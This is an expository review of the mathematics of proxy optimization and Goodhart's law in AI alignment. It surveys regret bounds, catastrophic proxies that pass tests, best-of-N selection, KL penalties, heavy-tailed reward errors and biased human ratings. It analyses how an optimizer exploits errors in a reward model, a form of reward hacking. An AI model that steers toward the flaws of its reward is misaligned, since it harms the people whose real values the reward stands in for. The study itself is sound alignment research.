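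Suppose that no attribute can go below zero. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's best state has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The system loses 5.9, or 29 percent of the achievable value. With revenue and engagement both at zero, diversity and well-being can change the total from 0 to 14.1, so the uniform error is at least 7.1, or 35 percent of the range. The system still achieves most of the value, even though the proxy is far from uniformly close.

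The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any given level of utility, the set of affordable states above that level must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level. The condition holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over attributes, cost always rises at some minimum rate, and the extra utility from spending more on an attribute shrinks towards zero. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits some attributes eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

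The result depends heavily on that proviso, which requires that the omitted attribute can fall so far that no gain elsewhere compensates for it. In the recommendation example with a floor of zero, the worst possible total was 0, so the loss was limited.

The paper also describes a restriction that makes the same omission harmless. If the machine must keep every omitted attribute unchanged, the designer's proxy can be the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their present levels. The proxy then equals the true utility at every permitted state. The restriction shrinks the reachable set enough to make the uniform error in the two-epsilon bound zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to stop a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

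### Neth's criticism of compactness

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that optimization drives omitted attributes to their lowest levels but argues that compactness does not explain the harm. His main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

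The best state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing happiness alone leads to happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. If the world starts with both features at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with both at 2, true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why optimizing the proxy does harm only in the first. The second case avoids a net loss because beauty cannot fall below zero, so it drops by only 2 while happiness rises by about 2.25.

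In another respect compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Neth takes the same example and maps x + y into the interval between 0 and 1 with a function that preserves the order of the states. The same states are best and the proxy leads to the same corner, but compactness now fails. This matters for value fragility because a scale from 0 for the worst conceivable future to 1 for the best can never satisfy the condition, and it has no "arbitrarily low" utilities.

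Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance is the assumption that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. Optimization puts all the omitted features at their lowest levels, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches the best state. Actual Balance is the assumption that some omitted feature is now above its lowest level, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then ends up doing more harm than leaving things alone. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If the papers now have some significance, and no number of wholly insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the policy will eventually make the department's research worse than it was.

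These conditions assume less about the utility scale than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks the states, and Minimal Balance only on which states it ranks highest. Because they use only rankings, they establish that there is a loss but not its size. Suppose the resource limit is x² + y² ≤ 1, neither feature can be negative, true utility is x + 0.01y and the proxy is x. The best state contains a little y, so Minimal Balance holds, and an agent maximizing the proxy sets y to zero. It loses only 0.00005 out of about 1. The relative error is half a percent, so an omission can be uniformly small when the omitted feature has little weight over the whole reachable set.

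Neth also questions the remedy of repeatedly changing the proxy, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proposes. At each step, the designer includes the attributes on which an extra unit of resources would do the most and the least good, and freezes the rest. In the model, this leads to the best state. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, when the difficulty of doing so was the reason for using a proxy.

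### Including everything but trading it off wrongly

Cross and colleagues ask whether a proxy that includes every attribute is safe. Their "tradeoff proxy" strictly increases with every attribute that increases true utility, but its tradeoff rates between attributes can differ from those of true utility. For example, true utility might be 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b.

The loss from this swap depends on which combinations are feasible. If a and b cannot be negative and a + b can be at most 1, the agent puts everything into b and gets a true utility of 1, half of what it would have gotten by putting everything into a. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1 instead, the agent chooses a mixture and gets 1.79 out of a possible 2.24, a loss of about a fifth.

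Their general result uses the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations where no attribute can rise without another falling. They assume that the feasible combinations are bounded. They call a proxy "η-catastrophic" if expected true utility ends up at or below η as optimization becomes unlimited, whatever optimization method the agent uses. Their Theorem 6.1 states that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

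One direction of the proof is short. A tradeoff proxy always has its maximum on the frontier, because any other state has an alternative that is better in some attribute and worse in none, and the proxy scores that alternative higher. So if every frontier point is worth more than η, maximizing a tradeoff proxy cannot lead to a state worth less than η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and construct an increasing function whose only maximum over the feasible set is at that point. They do this by fitting a surface through the gap between the feasible set and the combinations that would be better than the chosen point in every attribute. Maximizing some proxy that includes every attribute therefore leads to the worst point on the frontier.

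In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its proxy increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero, so some tradeoff proxy has its maximum there.

How bad this would be depends on the true utility. Suppose an agent chooses nonnegative amounts of meals, m, and satisfaction, q, with m² + q² ≤ 1, to maximize the proxy m + 0.01q. It chooses m of almost 1 and q of about 0.01. The table compares two possible true utilities.

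| True utility | Best achievable | At the agent's choice | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + q | 1.41 | 1.01 | 29% |
| mq + 0.01(m + q) | 0.51 | 0.02 | 96% |

In the second row, meals are worth little unless people enjoy them. The 96 percent loss means the relative error is at least 48 percent, close to the maximum, even though the proxy includes both attributes with the right signs. A tradeoff proxy therefore need not be uniformly close to the true utility.

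In the first row, the frontier limits losses more tightly than uniform accuracy does. The relative error is about 35 percent, so the two-epsilon bound allows a loss of 70 percent. But the worst point on the frontier is worth 1, so no tradeoff proxy can lose more than 29 percent. Knowing the full list of attributes is therefore valuable when every efficient compromise is decent.

Cross and colleagues also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if some feasible state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other. Two corners of a suitably tilted rhombus meet this condition. They call this possible but not very natural. Their theorem shows that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

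The companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, concedes that requiring a small uniform error excludes the worst proxies. But it argues that nobody could feasibly guarantee such a bound, because changing either function in one small region can change the uniform error drastically. The reward at s = 0.999 is one such change.

### Distance and dynamics

In these examples, whether values are fragile depends on how one measures a difference in values and on what the agent can do. In the discussion of Alex Turner's review, Turner and John Wentworth debated which of these matters more.

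Wentworth replied to Grace that the debate lacked a definition of distance. Two descriptions of value might be close in terms of human concepts but far apart in a neural network's internal representation. Values might be robust to errors that are small in the first sense but fragile to errors that are small in the second, and nobody knows how to formalize the first. Wentworth wanted people to ask under which distances human values are fragile.

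Turner replied that this leaves out the dynamics, or how an agent with the altered values affects the world. Two people could agree on a distance and still disagree about fragility if one imagines a single machine that quickly takes over and maximizes its utility function, while the other imagines many limited systems that people keep correcting.

Wentworth defended leaving the dynamics out. A question about fragility is useful if people can answer it once and apply the answer to many scenarios. A distance makes this possible by summarising what matters about each scenario. If one machine takes over quickly, the relevant distance probably depends on which things the machine treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes might count as similar if they are about equally profitable.

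By the end of the exchange, the two had largely agreed on how to formulate the problem. An agent maximizes an altered utility function over the states of the world, subject to constraints on which states it can reach. The question is which alterations, under which constraints, keep its choice close to the best according to the original function.

Wentworth illustrated this with a toy model. Near the best state, true utility is approximately a curved surface that falls steeply in some directions and gently in others. Moving a distance d from the best state in a direction with curvature λ lowers utility by about ½λd². A move of 0.1 therefore lowers it by 0.5 when λ = 100, but by only 0.00005 when λ = 0.01. If the constraints allow movement only in the gentle directions, even a badly wrong proxy does little harm, because every reachable state near the best one is nearly as good. If they allow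 movement in the steep directions, a small move in one of those directions lowers utility a lot.

Wentworth said the model has many problems. One is that the approximation holds only near the best state, but a strong optimizer with a wrong proxy may end up far from it. In the side-effect example, true utility has no curvature, and the loss comes entirely from how far the agent can go.

Uniform error is one distance under which values are robust, but it is a maximum over the states the agent can reach, so calculating it requires knowing what those states are. A distance that ignores this, such as the difference of 0.02 between the two weights on the side effect, is the same whether the loss is 0.01 or 10,000. Turner was therefore right that the dynamics matter, and Wentworth's approach can accommodate them if the distance covers every state the agent can bring about.

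## Why a small average error allows a large loss

The average error of a proxy is the expected gap between û and u when states are drawn from a given distribution, such as the one a designer uses to test the proxy. The designer can estimate it by drawing cases at random and comparing scores, so it is far easier to measure than the uniform error. But a small average error doesn't limit regret the way a small uniform error does.

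The proof of the two-epsilon bound fails at its third term, the proxy's overestimate of the chosen state ŝ. A small average error means the proxy is probably accurate at a state drawn from the test distribution, but the agent picks ŝ for its high proxy score rather than drawing it from that distribution.

Suppose an agent chooses among a million plans whose true utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The proxy scores every plan correctly except for one worthless plan, which it scores at 1. If every plan is equally likely to come up in a test, the average error is one in a million, and the correlation between proxy and true utility is above 0.99999. The agent picks the worthless plan and loses 0.99. Using the average error as ε would have given a maximum loss of 0.000002.

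An equally large error in the other direction would have been almost harmless. If the proxy underrates the best plan by 1 and scores the rest correctly, the agent picks the second-best plan and loses about a millionth of a unit of utility.

### Catastrophic proxies that pass strict tests

Cross and colleagues prove general versions of this example. In their model, researchers check that an agent's value function is close enough to the human one, then let the agent optimize the world. An optimizer is a rule that takes a starting probability distribution over states, a target function û and a level of optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states whose target value is close to the highest possible. The Boltzmann optimizer,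 for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kû(s)) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Another optimizer moves directly to a top-scoring state.

An η-catastrophic proxy is called catastrophic when η is the lowest possible true utility. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every optimizer and every starting distribution that gives all states some probability. A proxy that gives its top score to both the best and worst states is not catastrophic, because some optimizers would pick the best state.

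The test in their finite model limits the disagreement rate, which is the share of states where the proxy differs from true utility. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the average error can't exceed the disagreement rate. By Theorem 4.1, if true utility is not constant and no state has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when the test allows disagreement on at least one state. The proof builds such a proxy by taking the true utility function and changing the worst state's score to 1.

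In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two cause a crash.

| Switch settings | True utility | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

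With four states, a single mistake gives a disagreement rate of 25 percent, and anyone who checked all four would find it. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 states, and a single mistake gives a disagreement rate just below one in a million.

Theorem 4.2 covers true utility functions that take at least three values and may include perfect states. If there are P perfect states, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least P + 1 states, because proxy scores can't go above 1 and the proxy must therefore lower the scores of all the perfect states as well as raise the score of the worst one. The test can therefore be less strict when people would be fully satisfied with many outcomes. A proxy with fewer mistakes can still be unsafe. If its only mistake is to score the worst state at 1, that state ties with the perfect ones, and an agent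 might pick it.

In the continuous model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true utility function and the proxy are both continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. States are drawn from a distribution with a probability density, and a proxy passes the test if its error exceeds a tolerance α with probability less than β. Theorem 5.1 states that every true utility function has a catastrophic proxy that passes this test, however small α and β are.

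The proof adds a thin spike to the true utility function at its worst state. For example, suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, true utility is u(s) = s, and the test samples states uniformly with α = 0.02 and β = 0.01. We can build a catastrophic proxy in three steps:

- Raise all scores below 0.01 to 0.01, and lower all scores above 0.99 to 0.99.
- Within 0.003 of the worst state, s = 0, make the score climb in a straight line to 1 at s = 0.
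- Within 0.003 of s = 0.5, make the score drop in a straight line to 0 at s = 0.5, so that the proxy still spans the full range from 0 to 1.

The proxy is now off by more than 0.02 on at most 0.9 percent of states, so it passes, and its average error is about 0.003. But its only top-scoring state is s = 0, where true utility is zero. We can pass a stricter test by clipping the scores less and making the spikes thinner. Requiring the proxy to be continuous doesn't prevent this, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep.

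The theorem assumes that the sampling distribution is spread out. If the researchers always test the single worst state, the proxy must be roughly accurate at that state and can't be fully catastrophic. But a spike beside that state would still pass the test and could bring true utility arbitrarily close to zero.

Like their theorem about tradeoff proxies, these results show only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues call the one in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely training is to produce a bad proxy would require a prior over proxies, which their model doesn't include.

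### Coverage and the strength of optimization

Average error does limit regret if the agent's choices stay close enough to the test distribution. Write D(s) for the probability of state s in testing and π(s) for the probability that the agent ends up choosing it. Suppose that π(s) is at most C times D(s) for every state. Then the expected error at the agent's choice is

Σ π(s)|û(s) − u(s)| ≤ C Σ D(s)|û(s) − u(s)| = C × (average error).

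If the agent picks the distribution with the highest expected proxy score among those that respect the limit C, then by the same three-term proof it loses at most 2C times the average error compared with the best such distribution. When C = 1, the agent can only choose at random from the test distribution. An agent that always picks one plan out of a million equally likely ones has C = 1,000,000. In the example above, the bound is then 2, which is too large to rule out any possible loss.

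Intermediate levels of optimization do better in that example. Suppose the agent draws N different plans at random and picks the highest-scoring one. It can only pick a plan it has drawn, so C is at most N.

| Plans drawn, N | Chance of picking the worthless plan | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.988 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.891 |
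| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

The agent does best at about a thousand draws. Up to that point, more draws mostly help it find better plans, but after that they mostly raise the chance that it finds the mistake.

C grows with other kinds of optimization too. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities on the million plans has a C of about 270 at k = 100 and about 956,000 at k = 1,000. An agent that picks at random from the top one percent of plans has C = 100. (This is the idea behind quantilizers, agents that limit C by design.)

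*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for language models. A base model produces possible responses, and a reward model, a network usually trained on human judgements, scores them. Huang, Block and colleagues measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on responses from the base model. They measure coverage by averaging the ratio π(s)/D(s) over the responses a policy π produces, where D is now the base model's distribution. A lower number means the base model covers those responses better. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error on the policy's responses is at most the square root of the product of this coverage number and the mean squared error.

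They also show that better selection cannot remove the dependence on coverage, because no method can reliably tell a false high score from a true one that looks just like it. Their result covers methods that can use only samples from the base model, their probabilities and the reward model's scores. For any such method and any coverage number from 16 up to the highest possible, there is a problem where the method falls short of a policy with at most that coverage number by at least a quarter of the same square root. In the example with a million plans, the mean squared error is one in a million and a policy that always picks one plan has a coverage number of a million, so any such method loses at least a quarter of a unit on some problem with these figures.

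A common way to use a reward model is to draw N responses and return the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues prove that this method can achieve the best possible regret, up to constants, when N is well chosen and the base model is likely enough to produce each response that the better policy favours. They also prove that the method gets worse once N passes a threshold. On a set of school mathematics problems, they observed accuracy rise and then fall as N increased.

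Developers often try to keep a model close to its base model through policy regularization, which penalizes the distance between the two. How well this works depends on how the distance is measured. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of π(s)/D(s) over the trained policy's choices. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, which is Huang and colleagues' coverage number, minus one. Because a logarithm grows slowly, a KL penalty penalizes a policy only lightly for making a very rare state common.

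The table shows how much this matters for the million plans. Each row uses one measure of how far an agent departs from random choice. It gives the highest probability that the agent could put on the worthless plan while departing no further, by that measure, than picking the best of 1,000 draws does.

| What the limit applies to | Value for the best of 1,000 | Highest possible chance of the worthless plan |
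|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio π(s)/D(s) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Average ratio (chi-squared divergence plus one) | about 500 | about 2% |
| KL divergence | about 5.9 | about 48% |

Two agents can have the same KL divergence from the test distribution even if one picks the overrated plan once in a thousand times and the other picks it almost half the time. So we can infer little from a KL limit alone about the error at the agent's choice.

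### Unlimited errors that do little harm

Uniform accuracy guarantees a small loss, though the loss can also be small without it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy as the true goal plus an error and examines what happens when an agent keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. In most of the paper's cases, the error is independent of the goal.

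In the simplest case, true utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. Suppose the errors average 0.01. They have no upper limit, so the uniform error is infinite and the two-epsilon bound guarantees nothing. Yet as the agent becomes more selective, expected true utility rises to about 0.99 and stays there, so the agent loses about as much as the average error.

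To pass a very high selection threshold, an option worth 0 needs an error 1 larger than an option worth 1 does. If errors are exponentially distributed with mean 0.01, an error that much larger is e^100 times less likely, however high the threshold is. So nearly all the selected options are close to the best.

When errors instead follow a power law, extreme selection hardly distinguishes good options from bad ones. Suppose the probability of an error above x falls in proportion to x^(−2.5). At a threshold of 10, an option worth 1 is about 1.3 times as likely to pass as a worthless one. At a threshold of 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely. As the threshold increases, expected true utility first rises and then falls back to one half, the value of a random choice.

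El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on a proxy is useless and strong when it does harm. For small power-law errors and a bounded goal, they suggest as a rule of thumb that a proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14 percent of options, because selecting further may do harm. Selecting the top one percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures depend on the tails of the distributions. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the proxy remains useful until one selects less than about one option in 10^21.

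Thomas and Kwa (2023) reached similar conclusions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* for true utilities with no upper limit. Normal distributions have light tails, so a normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a one percent chance of being at least five above. When true utility and error are both normal, a very high proxy score is therefore more likely to combine a fairly high true utility with a fairly large error than to come entirely from one of them. As the proxy score rises, both parts grow without limit.

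A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than true utility's, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and expected true utility falls back to what it would be without selection. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

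One commenter objected to the name, since an outcome no better than the starting point isn't a catastrophe. The reply was that the starting point may be terrible. For a very capable system, an unselected outcome could mean putting the whole world into a random state. Carlsmith's argument from extremal Goodhart also uses this baseline. Whether the result supports value fragility therefore depends on what the agent would do without selection.

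### Heavy tails and KL penalties

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy can combine arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

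The proof uses a policy that makes extreme rewards slightly more common. If a policy raises the probability of a reward above t to 100/t, its expected reward is at least about 100. The table compares the resulting KL divergence when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, a heavy tail, and when it is e^(−t), a light tail.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
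|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.75 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 100.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same expected reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model by aiming for rarer and more extreme rewards. If the extreme rewards are due to error and true utility is light-tailed, this policy's expected true utility is about the same as the base model's, because the two behave alike nearly all the time. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed with no upper limit, the best policy's expected true utility grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

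A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reports that Cassidy Laidlaw has since proved a bound on the gap between proxy and true reward. The bound requires a minimum correlation between the two rewards under the base policy and a maximum chi-squared divergence from that policy. The commenter warns that the divergence limit is restrictive in practice, because a policy that can't make any outcome vastly more likely than the base policy does will probably be useful only if the base policy is already capable.

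Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with both models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed, as did the larger model's rewards for the chat model's text. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random strings had heavy tails.

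Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find strings with high rewards. The best string they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it one percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 units from that model. The policy would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very inefficient for that much divergence.

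The measurements are limited evidence against heavy tails in these two models. Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of the reward rather than of the error, so their results suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't prove it. Their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. A reward model with finitely many inputs also has a highest score, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But its rare errors can still be enormous compared with its ordinary ones, which is what matters in practice. This happens in the example of the million plans, even though every utility there lies between 0 and 1.

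### Errors that depend on true utility

The good results for light-tailed errors require the error to be independent of true utility, which is rarely realistic. Thomas and Kwa argue in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so the spread of true utility and the spread of error should increase together.

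A stronger objection, from a reviewer of the post, is that the usual worry about proxies is extremal failure, in which the proxy's errors are nothing like random noise. For example, smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but in a world with far more lifeless replicas of people than people, the number of smiling faces no longer indicates how much happiness there is.

Some kinds of dependence between the goal and the error are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that if the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy still raises the goal without limit. Under joint normality, the expected goal is a linear function of the proxy score, so a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal remains useful at extreme scores.

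This result fails for some other light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues consider a true utility that is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the proxy's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Everywhere else the proxy is exactly right. The error averages zero at every level of true utility and is never heavy-tailed. But the highest scores now come mainly from mediocre options with large errors, because the proxy has no error that could raise the scores of excellent options. Kwa and colleagues state that expected true utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because among the options with errors, those with true utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but the example still shows that expected true utility can stay bounded. It would grow without limit if the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every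 level, so making the proxy more accurate for excellent options prevents that growth.

A lighter-tailed error can cause a larger loss. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is near its minimum of zero. Selecting on the proxy then pushes the expected goal towards zero. If the error's probability density falls as the cube of its size, a threshold of ten times the smallest error leaves an expected goal of about a hundredth. If the density falls as the fourth power, which gives a lighter tail, the expected goal is about a thousandth, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence that the goal is near zero.

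El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection by the proxy lowers expected true utility without limit. At every level of true utility, the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance, so by those two measures the proxy is equally good everywhere. But the errors have a heavier tail for worse options, so as selection becomes stricter, worse options make up more of those that pass.

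El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer what the algorithm has already shown. The proxy captures the user's underlying taste correctly but underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape it. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems. The proxy fails because the algorithm changes the user, an effect that a test on fixed data would miss.

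## Whether training data can establish accuracy everywhere

To use the two-epsilon bound, a developer needs a reason to believe that a learned proxy is close to true utility at every reachable state, including unchecked ones. A good result on a test distribution is not enough, since a proxy with a thin spike at the worst state can pass. But a thin spike has to be steep, so if true utility and the proxy both change only gradually, close agreement at enough test points guarantees fairly close agreement in between.

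### Counting the test points

Suppose that neither u nor û changes by more than L per unit of distance between states. Suppose also that they agree within ε₀ at a set of test points, and that no state is farther than r from the nearest test point. Take any state s and let p be the test point nearest to it. Moving from s to p changes each function by at most Lr, and at p the functions differ by at most ε₀. So at every state

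|û(s) − u(s)| ≤ ε₀ + 2Lr,

and an agent that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2ε₀ + 4Lr.

Smoothness alone gives no better bound on the error. Even if û and u agree at every test point, û can rise at rate L with distance from the nearest one while u falls at the same rate, so that they differ by 2Lr at a state a distance r away.

Cross and colleagues object that nobody could feasibly guarantee a small uniform error. A limit on steepness partly answers this objection, because a change confined to a small region then has to be small. The remaining obstacle is the number of test points needed.

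Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one of those numbers. Let L be 1 and r be 0.05. If d is 1, 10 test points are enough: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For larger d, the developer needs every combination of these values, which is 10^d points. No other arrangement can use fewer, because each point covers a cube with sides of 0.1, and it takes 10^d such cubes to fill the space.

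| Numbers describing a state | Test points for r = 0.05 | Test points for r = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 10²⁶ |

If eight billion people each rated one state per second, they would need about 400 years to produce 10²⁰ ratings. The guarantee would also be weak. Even if the proxy matched true utility at every rated state, it could be off by 0.1 elsewhere, and the agent could lose 0.2 in true utility, which varies by at most 1 over the whole space.

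The developer also has to know L. They can calculate an upper limit on a neural network's steepness from its weights, but they have to assume one for the true utility function. If true utility falls from 1 at its target to 0 within a thousandth of a unit, L is at least 1,000, and the test points must be at least a thousand times closer together than if L were 1 to give the same guarantee.

### Learning a function that is itself a neural network

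Stronger assumptions than smoothness might reduce the number of samples needed. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) assumes that the unknown function is itself a neural network, and that the learner knows the number of layers and their widths. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The learner can ask for the function's exact value at any point, and can use earlier answers to choose the next point. It can use any method, including a randomized one, and has unlimited computing power.

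Berner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples a learner needs to guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere, for every network in the class. At high accuracy, the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights between −2 and 2, their formula gives a bound of about 10¹⁶⁰ samples when ε is 1/1024. For a small average squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only as a power of the number of inputs.

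The proof uses the fact that these networks can form a narrow bump, a function that is zero outside one small cube. If the bump is narrow enough for the number of samples, it can always be placed where none of them fall. Every sampled value is then zero, so the learner can't distinguish the bump from a function that is zero everywhere. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because any set of that many samples misses at least half of the possible bumps on a suitable grid.

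The result depends heavily on how large the weights can be and how much accuracy the learner needs. The table applies the formula to networks of the same shape.

| Limit on the weights in each layer | Samples required for error 1/1024 | Samples required for error 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight lies between −2 and 2 | about 10¹⁶⁰ | about 10¹⁴⁵ |
| The squares of the weights add up to at most 4 | about 7 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |

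A network that meets only the looser limit can rise from 0 at one corner of the input space to about 16 trillion at the opposite corner, so an error of 1/1024 is an extremely strict requirement. Under the tighter limit, with an error of 1/100, the theorem rules out almost no sample sizes, but that doesn't mean five samples are enough. Berner and colleagues also describe a method based on the covering argument that always works, and their formula for it gives about 10⁷⁰ samples in this case. They suspect that neither their lower bound nor upper bound is the best possible.

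Their experiments show a milder version of the problem in ordinary training. They trained "student" networks in 8,640 runs on samples from randomly generated "teacher" networks with one or three inputs. The largest errors stayed clearly above the average errors, and with one input they seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one case the largest error was about ten times the average, because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples. In a separate illustration, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

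The theorem is about the worst function in the class, and whether typical functions are nearly as hard to learn is an open question. Extra knowledge about the function can also make the task easy. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. So the theorem shows that knowing that human values would fit in a network of a certain size is not enough to guarantee that they can be learned accurately everywhere. It doesn't show that learning them this accurately is impossible.

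Universal approximation theorems, sometimes cited as a reason for confidence, state that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε above zero, some neural network is within ε of the function throughout the region. That network would satisfy the premise of the two-epsilon bound, but the theorems don't show that training will find it. Berner and colleagues' teachers are an extreme case, since a small network represents each one exactly and the samples still don't determine which network it is.

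The restriction to a bounded region matters too. A ReLU network's output is made of finitely many flat pieces, so it eventually follows a straight line in any direction. The farmer's true gain, x − x²/100, keeps curving downward. If doses can grow without limit, so will the error of any ReLU network, even one that fits the gain well for small doses.

### Ratings that are far from what people want

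The argument so far assumes that the learner receives exact values of the true utility function. Real training data come from people, and their ratings can be wrong. A proxy that reproduces every rating exactly still differs from true utility by the errors in the ratings, so ε₀ is as large as the largest of those errors. Adding test points makes r smaller but does not reduce ε₀.

Random errors are fairly easy to reduce by averaging. If independent ratings of a state scatter around its true utility with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10,000 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.003. But if every rater overrates the state by 0.2, the average stays about 0.2 too high however many raters there are.

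Yudkowsky argues that the errors in human ratings are systematic, so a system that perfectly learned and maximized the ratings would kill the people who gave them. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre accepts that a reward model trained on biased ratings will be wrong in places, and that people will lose some value there, but he asks why a small error in a predictable direction would be catastrophic.

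Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are nearly right. He thinks ratings are "spectacularly far off from what humans actually want in many regimes". He agrees that an approximate reward model is fine if it is approximately correct everywhere, which is the two-epsilon theorem in words. He adds that larger errors can be harmless where the model's score and the true utility are both very low.

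Wentworth draws some of his everyday examples from memory of a textbook on the psychology of well-being. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity don't match what they predicted or what they remember. He guesses that queues took up 95 percent of his time at a theme park but only 30 percent of his memory of it. A commenter on the dialogue gives a more extreme example. When asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukemia, most people will say there is no limit, and a system that took this literally would spend everything it had on one child.

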